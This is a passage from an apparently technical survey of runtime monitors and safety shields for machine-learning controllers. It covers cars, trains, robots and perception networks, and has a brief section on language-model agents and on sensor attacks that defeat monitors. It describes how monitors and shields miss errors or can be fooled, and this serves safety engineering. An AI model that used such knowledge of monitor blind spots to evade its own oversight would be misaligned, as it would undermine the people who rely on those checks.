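The rear car travels at v₁ and the front car at v₂. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate b₂. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a for the whole reaction time ρ, then brakes only at b₁, the rate it can guarantee.

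Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved that cars following this rule never collide. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every cycle. Here, the invariant is that the rear car, braking at b₁, would stop behind the point where the front car, braking at b₂, would stop. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is the smallest possible, since with any shorter gap some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a collision. A designer who wants a more permissive monitor therefore has to change the parameters.

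The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed parameters. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second. The rear car has a reaction time of 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 78 metres. Halving the reaction time reduces it to 58 metres, while raising the guaranteed braking to 6 m/s² instead reduces it to 48 metres. The proof covers all three sets of parameters, provided that the real cars stay within the assumed limits.

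The monitor that ModelPlex derives from this proof accepts a decision if the gap is at least the safe distance and the accelerations are within their limits, or if the rear car is braking at b₁ or harder or standing still. Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor in simulation on a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. It raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the collision that followed. They suggest choosing the parameters by simulating the cars with different values. In a head-on scenario, the cars stopped much closer together with a reaction time of 1 second than with 6 seconds.

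The monitor also checks the front car's acceleration against the model, so it can detect a failed assumption. But if the front car brakes harder than b₂, the monitor detects this only after the braking has begun, when the gap may already be too short.

When Prebet and colleagues applied the method to highway driving, they found a different mismatch, between the written description of the task and the simulator supplied for it. They repaired what they could, trained two neural networks in the simulator, and found numerous unsafe decisions when they checked the networks against the proved conditions. They call a disagreement between a proved model and a simulator a model-to-simulation gap, and warn that a network trained in a simulator with this gap can learn unsafe behaviour.

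### Tolerances for full driving software

Real driving software is far more complicated than any model that anyone can prove safe, so a monitor has to allow for some difference between them. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measured how much difference to allow for in part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. That part steers and accelerates the car towards successive target points on a planned route. Ishii proved that, under certain conditions, a simplified car stays close to an arc leading to its target and can reach the target to within a distance ε and a speed error εᵥ. A script then checked those conditions on recordings of simulated drives around Shinjuku in Tokyo.

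The proof holds for a range of tolerances, so Ishii tried 42 combinations. The table shows the results for four of them in the simpler of two simulators, as percentages of about 2,700 short stretches of driving.

| ε (m) | εᵥ (m/s) | Conditions held, car reached target | Conditions failed, car reached target anyway | Conditions failed, car missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 83.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
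| 0.05 | 0.8 | 63.9 | 6.6 | 20.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 70.4 | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 84.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The remaining 9 to 10% began in states that the proof does not cover. The car never missed its target while the conditions held, in any combination or in either simulator, so the monitor had no missed alarms. False alarms (fourth column) were rarest in the first row. Tighter tolerances produced more false alarms because they required more accuracy than the software had, and a looser speed tolerance also produced more. Ishii concluded that tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second fit the software best.

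Those figures describe how accurately Autoware drives in a simulator, not how accurately it needs to drive, which depends on how close the nearest kerb or cyclist is. Ishii also used the recordings to set the model's acceleration limit. The controller's commands were supposed to stay within 1 m/s², but some in the logs were larger, so Ishii set the limit at 1.5 m/s² to accommodate most of them.

### Bounds that tighten while the system runs

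A cautious guess at a parameter causes false alarms, as it did with the delivery robot's braking strength. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built shields that start with cautious bounds and tighten them using measurements taken during operation.

Their basic example is a train at position x with speed v that has to stop before a point e. Every T seconds its controller chooses between accelerating at A and braking at B. A fixed shield allows acceleration only if

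x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

This is the delivery robot's check written in symbols.

Now suppose the train does not respond exactly as commanded. When the controller asks for an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies only on the braking they guarantee, which is the lower bound on θ times B, minus the upper bound on φ. For a commanded braking of 1 m/s², bounds of 0.8 and 0.1 guarantee 0.7 m/s², and a train travelling at 20 m/s needs 286 metres to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.93 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 215 metres.

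Measurements are noisy, so any bound computed from them could be wrong. The designer therefore sets a safety budget, the total acceptable probability of failure, such as one in a million. Each update to the bounds uses part of this budget, and averaging many measurements gives a tighter bound for the same share of it. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its last bounds and remains safe with them. The component that chooses which measurements to average must not have access to their values, because it could otherwise select those that happened to look favourable.

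To use the method, a designer has to prove five things:

1. Whenever the invariant and the bounds hold, the system satisfies the safety requirement. The train's invariant is that it could still stop before e.
2. If the invariant holds at the start of a control cycle, it still holds at the end.
3. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the controller has at least one permitted action. For the train this is full braking.
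4. Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.
5. Every rule for computing a bound from measurements yields a valid one, allowing for the noise.

A computer can settle all five automatically when the equations of motion have polynomial solutions and the unknowns are plain numbers. Otherwise, a person may have to help with the proof.

In one case study, a reinforcement learning agent had to learn to bring a train to a station quickly without overshooting, on tracks whose slope varied in unknown ways. On one kind of track, an agent without a shield overshot about 103 times in 400,000 training steps and ended with an average score of 10.0. An agent whose shield relied on the worst possible slope never overshot but scored only 5.8. With the adaptive shield, the agent never overshot and scored 9.1, so tightening the bounds recovered nearly four-fifths of the score lost with the fixed shield.

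The simulated trains never overshot, as the theory predicts, because the tracks obeyed the shield's assumptions. The designers had supplied the steepest possible slope, the fastest rate at which the slope could change along the track, and the size of the measurement noise. If the slope changed faster than they had assumed, a measurement from a little way back could give a false bound on the slope at the train's current position. The method lets the system measure the slope, but someone still has to choose the safety budget and the numbers that make the measurements usable.

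### Editing commands with a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a diagram of modes, such as a thermostat's "on" and "off", with equations for how quantities change in each mode and conditions for staying in a mode or moving to another. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a hybrid automaton as the property to be monitored. Its enforcer, a kind of shield, passes on a command only if the automaton can make the corresponding move. The enforcer can also use the automaton's equations to calculate when the system will reach the limit of its current mode, and act at that moment without waiting for the next command.

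One example is a cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). A faulty controller issues a command every second and, without an enforcer, would let the gap fall below 10 metres. The automaton has five modes and permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
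|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | 10.0 | Accelerate | Delays it |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | 10.0 | None | Releases the delayed command |
| 3.00 | 104.7 | 12.7 | Accelerate | Passes it on |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | 19.4 | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 6.00 | 95.6 | 19.4 | Cruise | Passes it on |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | 19.4 | Accelerate | Suppresses it |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | 19.4 | None | Inserts "decelerate" |
| 15.00 | 55.6 | 15.0 | None | None |

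The equations determine the times of the inserted commands, 5.22 and 10.67 seconds, once the automaton has its limits of 100 and 70 metres. The limits themselves have a less clear origin. Sarwar and colleagues begin with a curve that gives the highest safe speed for each gap d:

√(v₂² + 2K(d − 10)),

where v₂ is the speed of the car in front and K is the maximum braking rate, 6 m/s². Rearranged, this is the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance for two cars that brake equally hard, with no reaction time and with 10 metres added. Sarwar and colleagues then cut the curve into four segments and use the segments to set the automaton's limits, without explaining why the cuts fall where they do.

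Even at the car's maximum speed of 120 km/h, the curve requires a gap of only about 86 metres, less than the fixed limit of 100. A designer could justify 100 by adding 0.4 seconds of reaction time, about 13 metres at that speed, but Sarwar and colleagues give no such calculation. A fixed limit is also too cautious for a slower car. When the enforcer suppressed the command at 9 seconds, the car was travelling at 19.4 metres per second, and the curve would have allowed 32. At 1 second the enforcer delayed acceleration in a car that was slower than the one in front and falling further behind. By the end of the trace the gap had almost stopped shrinking and was more than five times the required distance.

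Safety also depends more on the limits than the formal guarantee suggests. Sarwar and colleagues count a property as enforceable if, from every acceptable state, at least one command leads to another acceptable state. This condition covers only the instant of the switch. Suppose the limits allowed a car to be 10.1 metres behind the one in front and closing at 15 metres per second. The car could satisfy the condition by switching to its braking mode, but the gap would still fall below 10 metres within a hundredth of a second. Trying to prove that the invariant holds through every control cycle, as Feng and colleagues require, would reveal the problem with such limits.

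The enforcer responded to each command in 4.67 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a controller that issues one command a second. The method works only for classes of automata in which a computer can decide which states the system can reach, and the evaluation used a single simulated scenario.

### When the measurements are wrong

All these monitors treat the measured state as the true one. If the sensor that reads the pole's angle is off by a few degrees, the pendulum's monitor may compute 0.9 and leave the network in control when the pole can no longer be recovered. Feng and colleagues allow for noise in the measurements they use to tighten their bounds, but the shield for their train treats position and speed as exact. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work.

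A designer can easily allow for an error with a known limit. If a laser scanner is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, adding 0.3 metres to every trigger distance restores the guarantee but causes some extra false alarms. If errors are random and their frequency is known, the designer can still calculate the probability of harm over a given period. Deliberate interference may have neither a limit nor a frequency. Simplex-style guarantees assume that the monitor's estimate is correct or has an error with a known rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that these guarantees fail once corruption affects too many of the monitor's measurements.

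Designers can reduce the risk by choosing suitable sensors and separating the monitor from the software it guards. On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the camera feeds only the untrusted part of the system. The monitor uses the laser scanner, which measures distance directly, so no learned component is needed to interpret its readings. The monitor also runs in a separate virtual machine without internet access, so an intruder who took over the neural network could not alter those readings. A dirty or misaligned scanner would still give the monitor bad readings, and detecting that requires another check, such as comparing the scanner with a second sensor.

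## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Methods based on ellipsoids, proofs and automata require a person to design something first, such as a fallback controller, a control rule or a set of modes. An algorithm can do more of the design if it has a model that lists the possible states, the available actions and the ways the environment might respond. It works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe forever. The shield then blocks any action that might take the system out of that set.

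### A game against the environment

The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The system picks an action, and the opponent picks the next state from those the model allows. This works even for winds and currents, which have no intentions, because a strategy that is safe against the worst response is also safe against any other.

In one example, a motorboat is on a stretch of river divided into six cells, with a waterfall in cell 6. In each step the boat can move one cell upstream, stay in place or move one cell downstream. In the same step the current may also carry it downstream, by up to one cell if it started the step in cells 1 to 3 and up to two if it started in cell 4 or 5, where the river is faster. The boat cannot go upstream of cell 1. The table shows where each action can lead.

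| Starting cell | Upstream | Hold | Downstream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | Kept, all three actions allowed |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Kept, upstream and hold allowed |
| 3 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Kept, only upstream allowed |
| 4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–6 | Removed in round 2 |
| 5 | 4–6 | 5–6 | 6 | Removed in round 1 |

The algorithm starts with cells 1 to 5 and repeatedly removes every cell where all actions might lead out of the remaining set. The first round removes cell 5, because the current may carry the boat over the waterfall even if it heads upstream. Cell 4 remains, because heading upstream from there leads to cell 5 at worst. The second round removes cell 4, which has no safe action once cell 5 is gone. Cells 1 to 3 each have an action that keeps the boat within those cells, so the third round removes nothing and the algorithm stops.

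Corsi and colleagues write the procedure for any finite model. If S is the current set and f(x, u) is the set of states that may follow state x under action u, the algorithm repeatedly replaces S with

{x in S : for some action u, every state in f(x, u) is in S}

until S stops shrinking. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in S. No shield for the same model can allow more and still guarantee safety. The final set resembles a recoverable region, except that it does not depend on any particular fallback controller.

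Some properties depend on the past, such as the traffic-light rule that one road's light must turn red before the other's turns green. For these properties, the designer adds a record of the relevant past to each state and runs the same algorithm on the longer list of states.

A different model of the current would give a different shield. If the current never carried the boat more than one cell, the algorithm would keep all of cells 1 to 5. If the current could carry the boat two cells from any cell, the algorithm would remove every cell, and no shield would exist.

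### What a risk limit means

A classical shield like the boat's ignores how likely an outcome is. Even if a two-cell push happened only once in a million steps, the algorithm would still remove every cell. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a shield may block most actions. A probabilistic shield instead accepts some risk, with a limit that the designer sets. Its model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives a probability for each possible next state.

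A shield's 1% limit on the risk of failure can apply to each step or to a whole run. If the shield allows an independent 1% risk at every step, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 1,000 steps, failure is almost certain. Keeping the risk for a 100-step run to 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per step.

The ambiguity remains even when the shield looks further ahead. The software library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines an action's risk as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is within the limit. But the agent may not behave that safely, because the shield lets it take another risk at the next step.

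A shield that checks each action separately can let the total risk exceed its limit, as in an example from Heck and colleagues. An agent passes through three stages. The last carries an unavoidable 10% risk of failure, and in each of the first two the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. Suppose the limit is 20%. Taking the risky action in the first stage and the safe one in the second gives a total risk of 19%, so the shield allows the first risky action. In the second stage, the risky action again carries a 19% risk from that point on, so the shield allows that too. An agent that takes both fails 27.1% of the time. To enforce the limit, the shield would have to remember that the agent took the first risky action and block the second.

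*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested limits of 0.01 and 0.001 on an agent that had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. On each slippery tile, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding in the direction the tile sloped. With either limit, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in, while an agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. The limit determines how far from the lava the agent has to stay, but neither value came from a requirement on how often the agent may fall. A few falls still occurred with a shield. Where no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones.

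A second test used a limit of zero. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, and the shield assumed that the adversary would make the moves that were worst for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and evade the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade it reliably.

### Why no shield can enforce a risk limit perfectly

With a limit of zero, a classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield does both.

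In their proof, a fair coin sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit that destroys the robot. The robot's probability of being destroyed must not exceed 50%. A plan to take the fatal exit in only one room meets this limit, whichever room it is, but a plan to take it in both rooms does not.

Now the robot is in the left room and heads for the fatal exit. The limit applies to a probability over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one run and has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the robot, it may be interfering with one that meets the limit. If it lets the robot through, it has to block the fatal exit in the right room, where it may interfere with a robot with the opposite plan.

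The designer therefore has to trade safety against permissiveness. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else, so it never blocks a safe agent but can let an unsafe one through. A "pessimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as unsafely as possible, which makes the shield safe, but it was overly conservative in the experiments.

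Heck and colleagues also propose a compromise called a saturated shield, which is safe but would break the limit if it allowed any more behaviour. The two rooms have many saturated shields. One allows the fatal exit only on the left and another only on the right. Others allow it with probability p on the left and 1 − p on the right. The 50% limit does not determine which to use, so the designer must also choose one.

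One algorithm builds a shield from a log of situations and the agent's choices in them. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds permissions from the log one at a time, keeping each only if the most dangerous agent the shield would then allow still meets the risk limit. The order matters because early permissions use up allowed risk that later ones might need. The shield can also learn while in operation, provided it changes only between runs, because updating it during a run can let unsafe agents through.

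In one test, a simulated drone made deliveries on a grid where it could crash into other drones. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety crashed in 24% of runs. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash and, in brackets, the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed.

| Limit for the whole run | Classical shield | Shield that checks each action separately | Shield built from a log |
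|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 1.0% (22%) |
| 5% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) |
| 20% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |

The shield that checks each action separately went from blocking nearly as much as the classical shield to blocking nothing. In a power-management task, it blocked nothing even when the limit was 1%, and the agent failed 48% of the time. Heck and colleagues say this type of shield is hard to tune.

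The shield that was built from a log always kept the crash rate within the limit, but the agent crashed as often as the limit allowed. If an agent ignores safety, a 5% limit can lead to a 5% crash rate, so a designer should set the limit no higher than what the operator would accept as the actual crash rate. The guarantee also assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

### When the probabilities are estimates

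Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. Suppose a robot crosses a tile 100 times without slipping. The observed slip rate is zero, and a shield that used it as the slip probability would treat slipping as impossible. But under the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals, the true probability could be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. A model contains many such probabilities, and the shield's guarantee depends on all the intervals being correct at once. If the model has 1,000 intervals, 95% confidence that all of them are correct raises the upper limit for this tile to 10%. With 10,000 crossings and no slips, that limit falls to 0.1%.

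Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields from such intervals. They again assume an opponent, but this one picks the worst probabilities that the intervals permit.

The shield also keeps a violation budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still use. The budget starts at the risk limit. Before each step, the agent assigns a share to each possible next state. The average of these shares, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the remaining budget, even under the worst-case probabilities. In the example with two rooms, a robot with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to the left room and nothing to the right if the coin is fair. If the coin's probability of landing on "left" is only known to be between 45% and 55%, the shield assumes 55%, and the robot can assign at most about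 91% to the left room.

Dividing the budget in advance gives the shield the information it lacked in the impossibility proof, namely what the robot may do in the other room. This lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that their shield admits only safe strategies, including every strategy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. However, the agent must also choose how to divide the budget at every step, so the shield no longer works with a controller that outputs only actions.

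The experiments tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with 95% confidence and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The method's shields met the required level of safety at every sample size for which one could be built. Shields based on the obvious estimates of the probabilities often allowed high rewards but frequently missed the required level when samples were small or moderate. In one Pacman version, small samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required level. With more data, rewards under the method's shields approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

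The tests measured safety over only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. A controller that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without failing, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

No number of samples can show that an event is impossible, so the proof requires the user to state either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability that any transition can have. The user also needs a simulator that can start from any state, and must choose a confidence level and a risk limit.

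### Dividing continuous motion into cells

A hybrid system has infinitely many states, so we cannot list them all, as we can for the river. Brorholt's student thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022), divided the states into cells, and *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* developed the method further.

The main example is a player who has to keep a ball bouncing. The ball's state is its height and velocity. The ball starts between 7 and 10 metres up and loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The ball counts as dead when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less. Without a shield, a learning program that lost 1 point per hit and 1,000 for a dead ball found a strategy that needed about 48 hits in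 two minutes but could still let the ball die.

To compute a shield, the algorithm divides the plane of heights and velocities into rectangular cells. It places a regular pattern of points, for example 16, in each cell and simulates 0.1 seconds of motion from each point under each action. The cells where the simulations end become the opponent's possible moves. The algorithm then removes cells as it did for the river.

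The method makes two kinds of error, in opposite directions. One is excessive caution, which comes from treating all the states in a cell alike. If hitting the ball is dangerous from one corner of a cell, the shield forbids it in the whole cell. Brorholt found that coarser grids gave more cautious shields, and that a coarse enough grid could leave no safe action even in the starting state. Finer grids quickly use up memory. For heights from 0 to 10 metres and velocities from −14 to 14 metres per second, cells with sides of 0.1 give 28,000 cells, and sides of 0.01 give 2.8 million. A grid over five variables, with 100 divisions of each, would have 10 billion cells.

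The second error makes the shield less safe. Simulations from a few points can miss a cell that the ball could reach from another point, and the shield may then allow an action it should block. Calculating the reachable cells exactly would avoid this, but that problem is undecidable for hybrid systems. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* therefore states that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach" and uses a statistical test. After computing a shield, the researchers simulate many runs and count the failures. If 1,000 runs produce none, the probability of failure per run is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. This test can reveal that too few points were sampled per cell, but it can't reveal an error in the model, because the same model generates the test runs.

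The other case studies include a cruise control, two industrial examples, and a "random walk" in which an agent must cover a set distance before time runs out by choosing between slow moves with a small penalty and fast moves with a larger one. In Brorholt's experiments on the random walk and the ball, no run with a shield broke the safety property. The later paper reports that a moderate number of samples was enough in practice. Computation can still be slow, and the code published with *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* comes with a warning that the longest experiment takes about 80 hours.

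*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that implements the method in Uppaal, a program for modelling timed and hybrid systems. The user supplies the model and the safety property, and sets the cell size, the number of sample points along each dimension and the number of simulations to run from each point. Running several simulations from each point matters when the motion is random. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a dangerous outcome from every point in a cell. With one simulation from each of 16 points, the chance of missing the danger is 85%. With 20 simulations from each point, that chance falls to 4%.

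The user also has to decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues used heights up to 11 metres and velocities up to 13 metres per second in either direction, but a hard hit can push the ball beyond those bounds. If the user declares that leaving the grid is safe, the shield permits such hits. If the user declares it unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, even though a fast ball is in no danger of stopping. The tool can instead make this choice by sampling states outside the grid. In this example it chose "unsafe" because it found dead balls among the samples, including one at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26 metres per second, a state that could never occur.

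Leaving variables out of the grid saves memory, but it can produce an unsafe shield if an omitted variable affects the motion, because the tool gives every omitted variable its value from the model's starting state. Omitting the ball's velocity would therefore be risky, though a running count of hits can be left out without harm.

### Unsafe sets that change during operation

The shields described so far assume that the unsafe states are fixed in advance. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building, however, discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds to the unsafe set. Recomputing the shield at every step is slow. Computing a shield in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because a visible area of 400 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

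Corsi and colleagues instead compute 400 shields in advance, one for an obstacle in each cell. When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, it allows only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow. This can leave a state with no actions, for example if one obstacle rules out everything except turning left and another rules out everything except turning right. The algorithm therefore runs the removal procedure again, which is now faster because most of the dangerous transitions are already gone.

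The shield also protects the robot from obstacles it cannot see yet by treating everything beyond the visible area as unsafe, so the robot must always be able to stay inside that area. A newly visible obstacle may still leave the next shield with no safe action at the robot's current position. The robot then keeps using the old shield until it reaches a position that a new shield covers. The old shield remains valid because the obstacles do not move, so this approach does not guarantee safety around moving people or vehicles.

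The robot in the experiments had three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. The model allowed for disturbances of up to 0.01 units in each coordinate and 0.02 radians in heading per step. For each cell and action, Corsi and colleagues calculated a set of cells certain to include every possible next state, rather than estimating the set by sampling. The shield is therefore safe whenever the model is right, but less permissive than it could be.

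Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid, with cells 0.1 units wide, and 19 minutes for the finest, with cells 0.06 units wide. Over 70 random navigation tasks, adapting the shield was up to five times faster than recomputing it. But the average adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and the model's control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to slow down, pause or rely on the old shield during the adaptation. In some simulations the robot stayed safe but got stuck.

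### Repairing a false assumption

A model can also be wrong about how the environment behaves. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) states the environment's behaviour as explicit assumptions, so that a program can check them during operation and repair them when they fail. The shield then ensures that the system meets its guarantees if the environment satisfies these assumptions.

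The first example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the original shield has no valid action.

When a checker observes a violated assumption, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A second program then tests whether any controller could still keep all the guarantees. If none could, the learning program weakens the guarantees too, and the second program computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule is that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane.

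The same test can reveal assumptions that the designer forgot. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water to always clear eventually. The test showed that no controller could ensure this, because methane might persist forever and keep the pump off. So they added the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row, which is long enough to pump the water out.

In the experiments, agents trained under the original assumption and then faced conditions that broke it. The agent with a fixed shield enforcing both pump rules succeeded throughout training but failed every test. The agent with the repairing shield succeeded in every test, with the shield overriding 19% of its actions. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast as assumed once it fell to a certain level. Fixed shields based on the old rate failed in almost every test, while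 the repaired shield never let the oxygen run out. The repair achieved this by dropping the requirement to reach some of the divers.

"Success" in these results means meeting the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the original ones. Under the repaired pump rule, the mine may flood while methane is present. The opposite repair, running the pump in high water despite the methane, would also remove the contradiction but would risk an explosion. Choosing between the repairs requires a judgement about which danger matters more in the mine, and the two original rules do not include one. Someone would have to rank the guarantees in advance or approve each repair. Georgescu and colleagues make approval easier by keeping the changes readable.

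The method also needs an expert to write a complete initial specification, and a way to translate sensor readings into true-or-false statements such as "methane is present". It can respond only after an assumption has failed. The search for a repair can be slow when the specification is large, which is a problem for any machine that cannot safely pause.

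## Monitors for perception and language models

The monitors and shields described so far check quantities that sensors can measure, such as position and speed. A camera-based system may have no such quantity to check. Suppose a monitor checks that a car keeps a minimum distance from every pedestrian, but the car's only estimate of that distance comes from its perception network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor would register no violation, even if the car were about to hit that person.

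Language-model agents have the same problem. In such an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running code or transferring money, and carries them out by calling software tools. If the agent pays the wrong person, the call to the payment tool looks just like a correct one.

A second sensor sometimes helps, as the laser scanner did on the rover that Nesti and colleagues built. But Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that for tasks such as image recognition, there is often no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Hand-written rules about neuron values do not solve this problem, since a single neuron has no clear meaning.

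### Properties that stand in for the hazard

Monitors for these components check something that tends to accompany mistakes. There are four common choices:

- **Unfamiliar input.** The monitor compares the input with the training data. It might compress each image and rebuild it with a program fitted to the training images, and raise an alarm when the rebuilt image is poor.
- **Unusual activations.** Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally on the way to its answer. The monitor records their range on the training data and raises an alarm when new ones fall outside it.
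- **Low confidence.** A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest one is below a threshold.
- **Conflict over time.** The monitor raises an alarm when a label flips between video frames or an object vanishes and returns.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) includes two images that make good test cases: a heavily brightened photograph of a cat, which the network still labels correctly, and an ordinary photograph of a frog, which it labels "ship".

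| What the monitor checks | Brightened cat, labelled correctly | Ordinary frog, labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | False alarm | Missed alarm |
| Unusual activations | False alarm if the brightness shifts the activations | Missed alarm if the activations resemble a ship's |
| Low confidence | False alarm if the network is right but unsure | Missed alarm if the network is confident |
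| Conflict over time | No alarm if the label stays "cat" | Missed alarm if the label stays "ship" |

Checking for unfamiliar input gets both cases wrong by definition. The other checks depend on the network, and they often fail too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. A detector based on activations scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even with the largest they tested, some new kinds of object were indistinguishable from familiar ones.

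Confidence did not reliably separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs that contained several objects produced low confidence, because several labels were reasonable. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the network's classes, produced as much confidence as familiar images. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks. Li and colleagues were testing whether these methods detect unfamiliarity, not errors, but the two goals coincide for new kinds of object, since every label the network can give is wrong.

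Checking whether a network's outputs conflict over time is simple and does not require access to the network's internals. It can catch the error when a pedestrian disappears from the output and then reappears, but not when the network never detects the pedestrian.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a newer kind of check for a network that guides aircraft to a runway, which is to discard a prediction when the internal features the network normally relies on are absent. An image can look valid and produce a confident prediction without those features. Engineers must first identify which features matter, and the check would not catch errors where the features are present but the network combines them wrongly.

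### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors, and that an input's unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for them. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it answers correctly. An ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside this scope. Because the scope depends on the network, retraining changes what the monitor should reject.

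They argue in part that unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. As they raised the brightness of test images in three steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. People could disagree about whether the images from the first step, which the network still mostly got right, count as unfamiliar. It is usually much clearer whether an answer is wrong, and engineers can check this on any labelled dataset.

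To measure how much the difference matters, the researchers paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool a network. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. For new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most test cases. It missed more for altered images, and also rejected many of the network's correct answers on them.

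The share of missed errors would probably be much higher in most real systems, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of these tests. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 images show a new kind of object, and that the network is 94% accurate on the rest. It makes 100 errors on the new objects and 594 on familiar ones. The perfect detector would catch only those 100 errors, or 14% of all errors.

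Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors on the same test cases. The most cautious monitor when judged by errors was not the most cautious when judged by unfamiliarity, so a designer who relied on the usual benchmarks could pick the wrong monitor.

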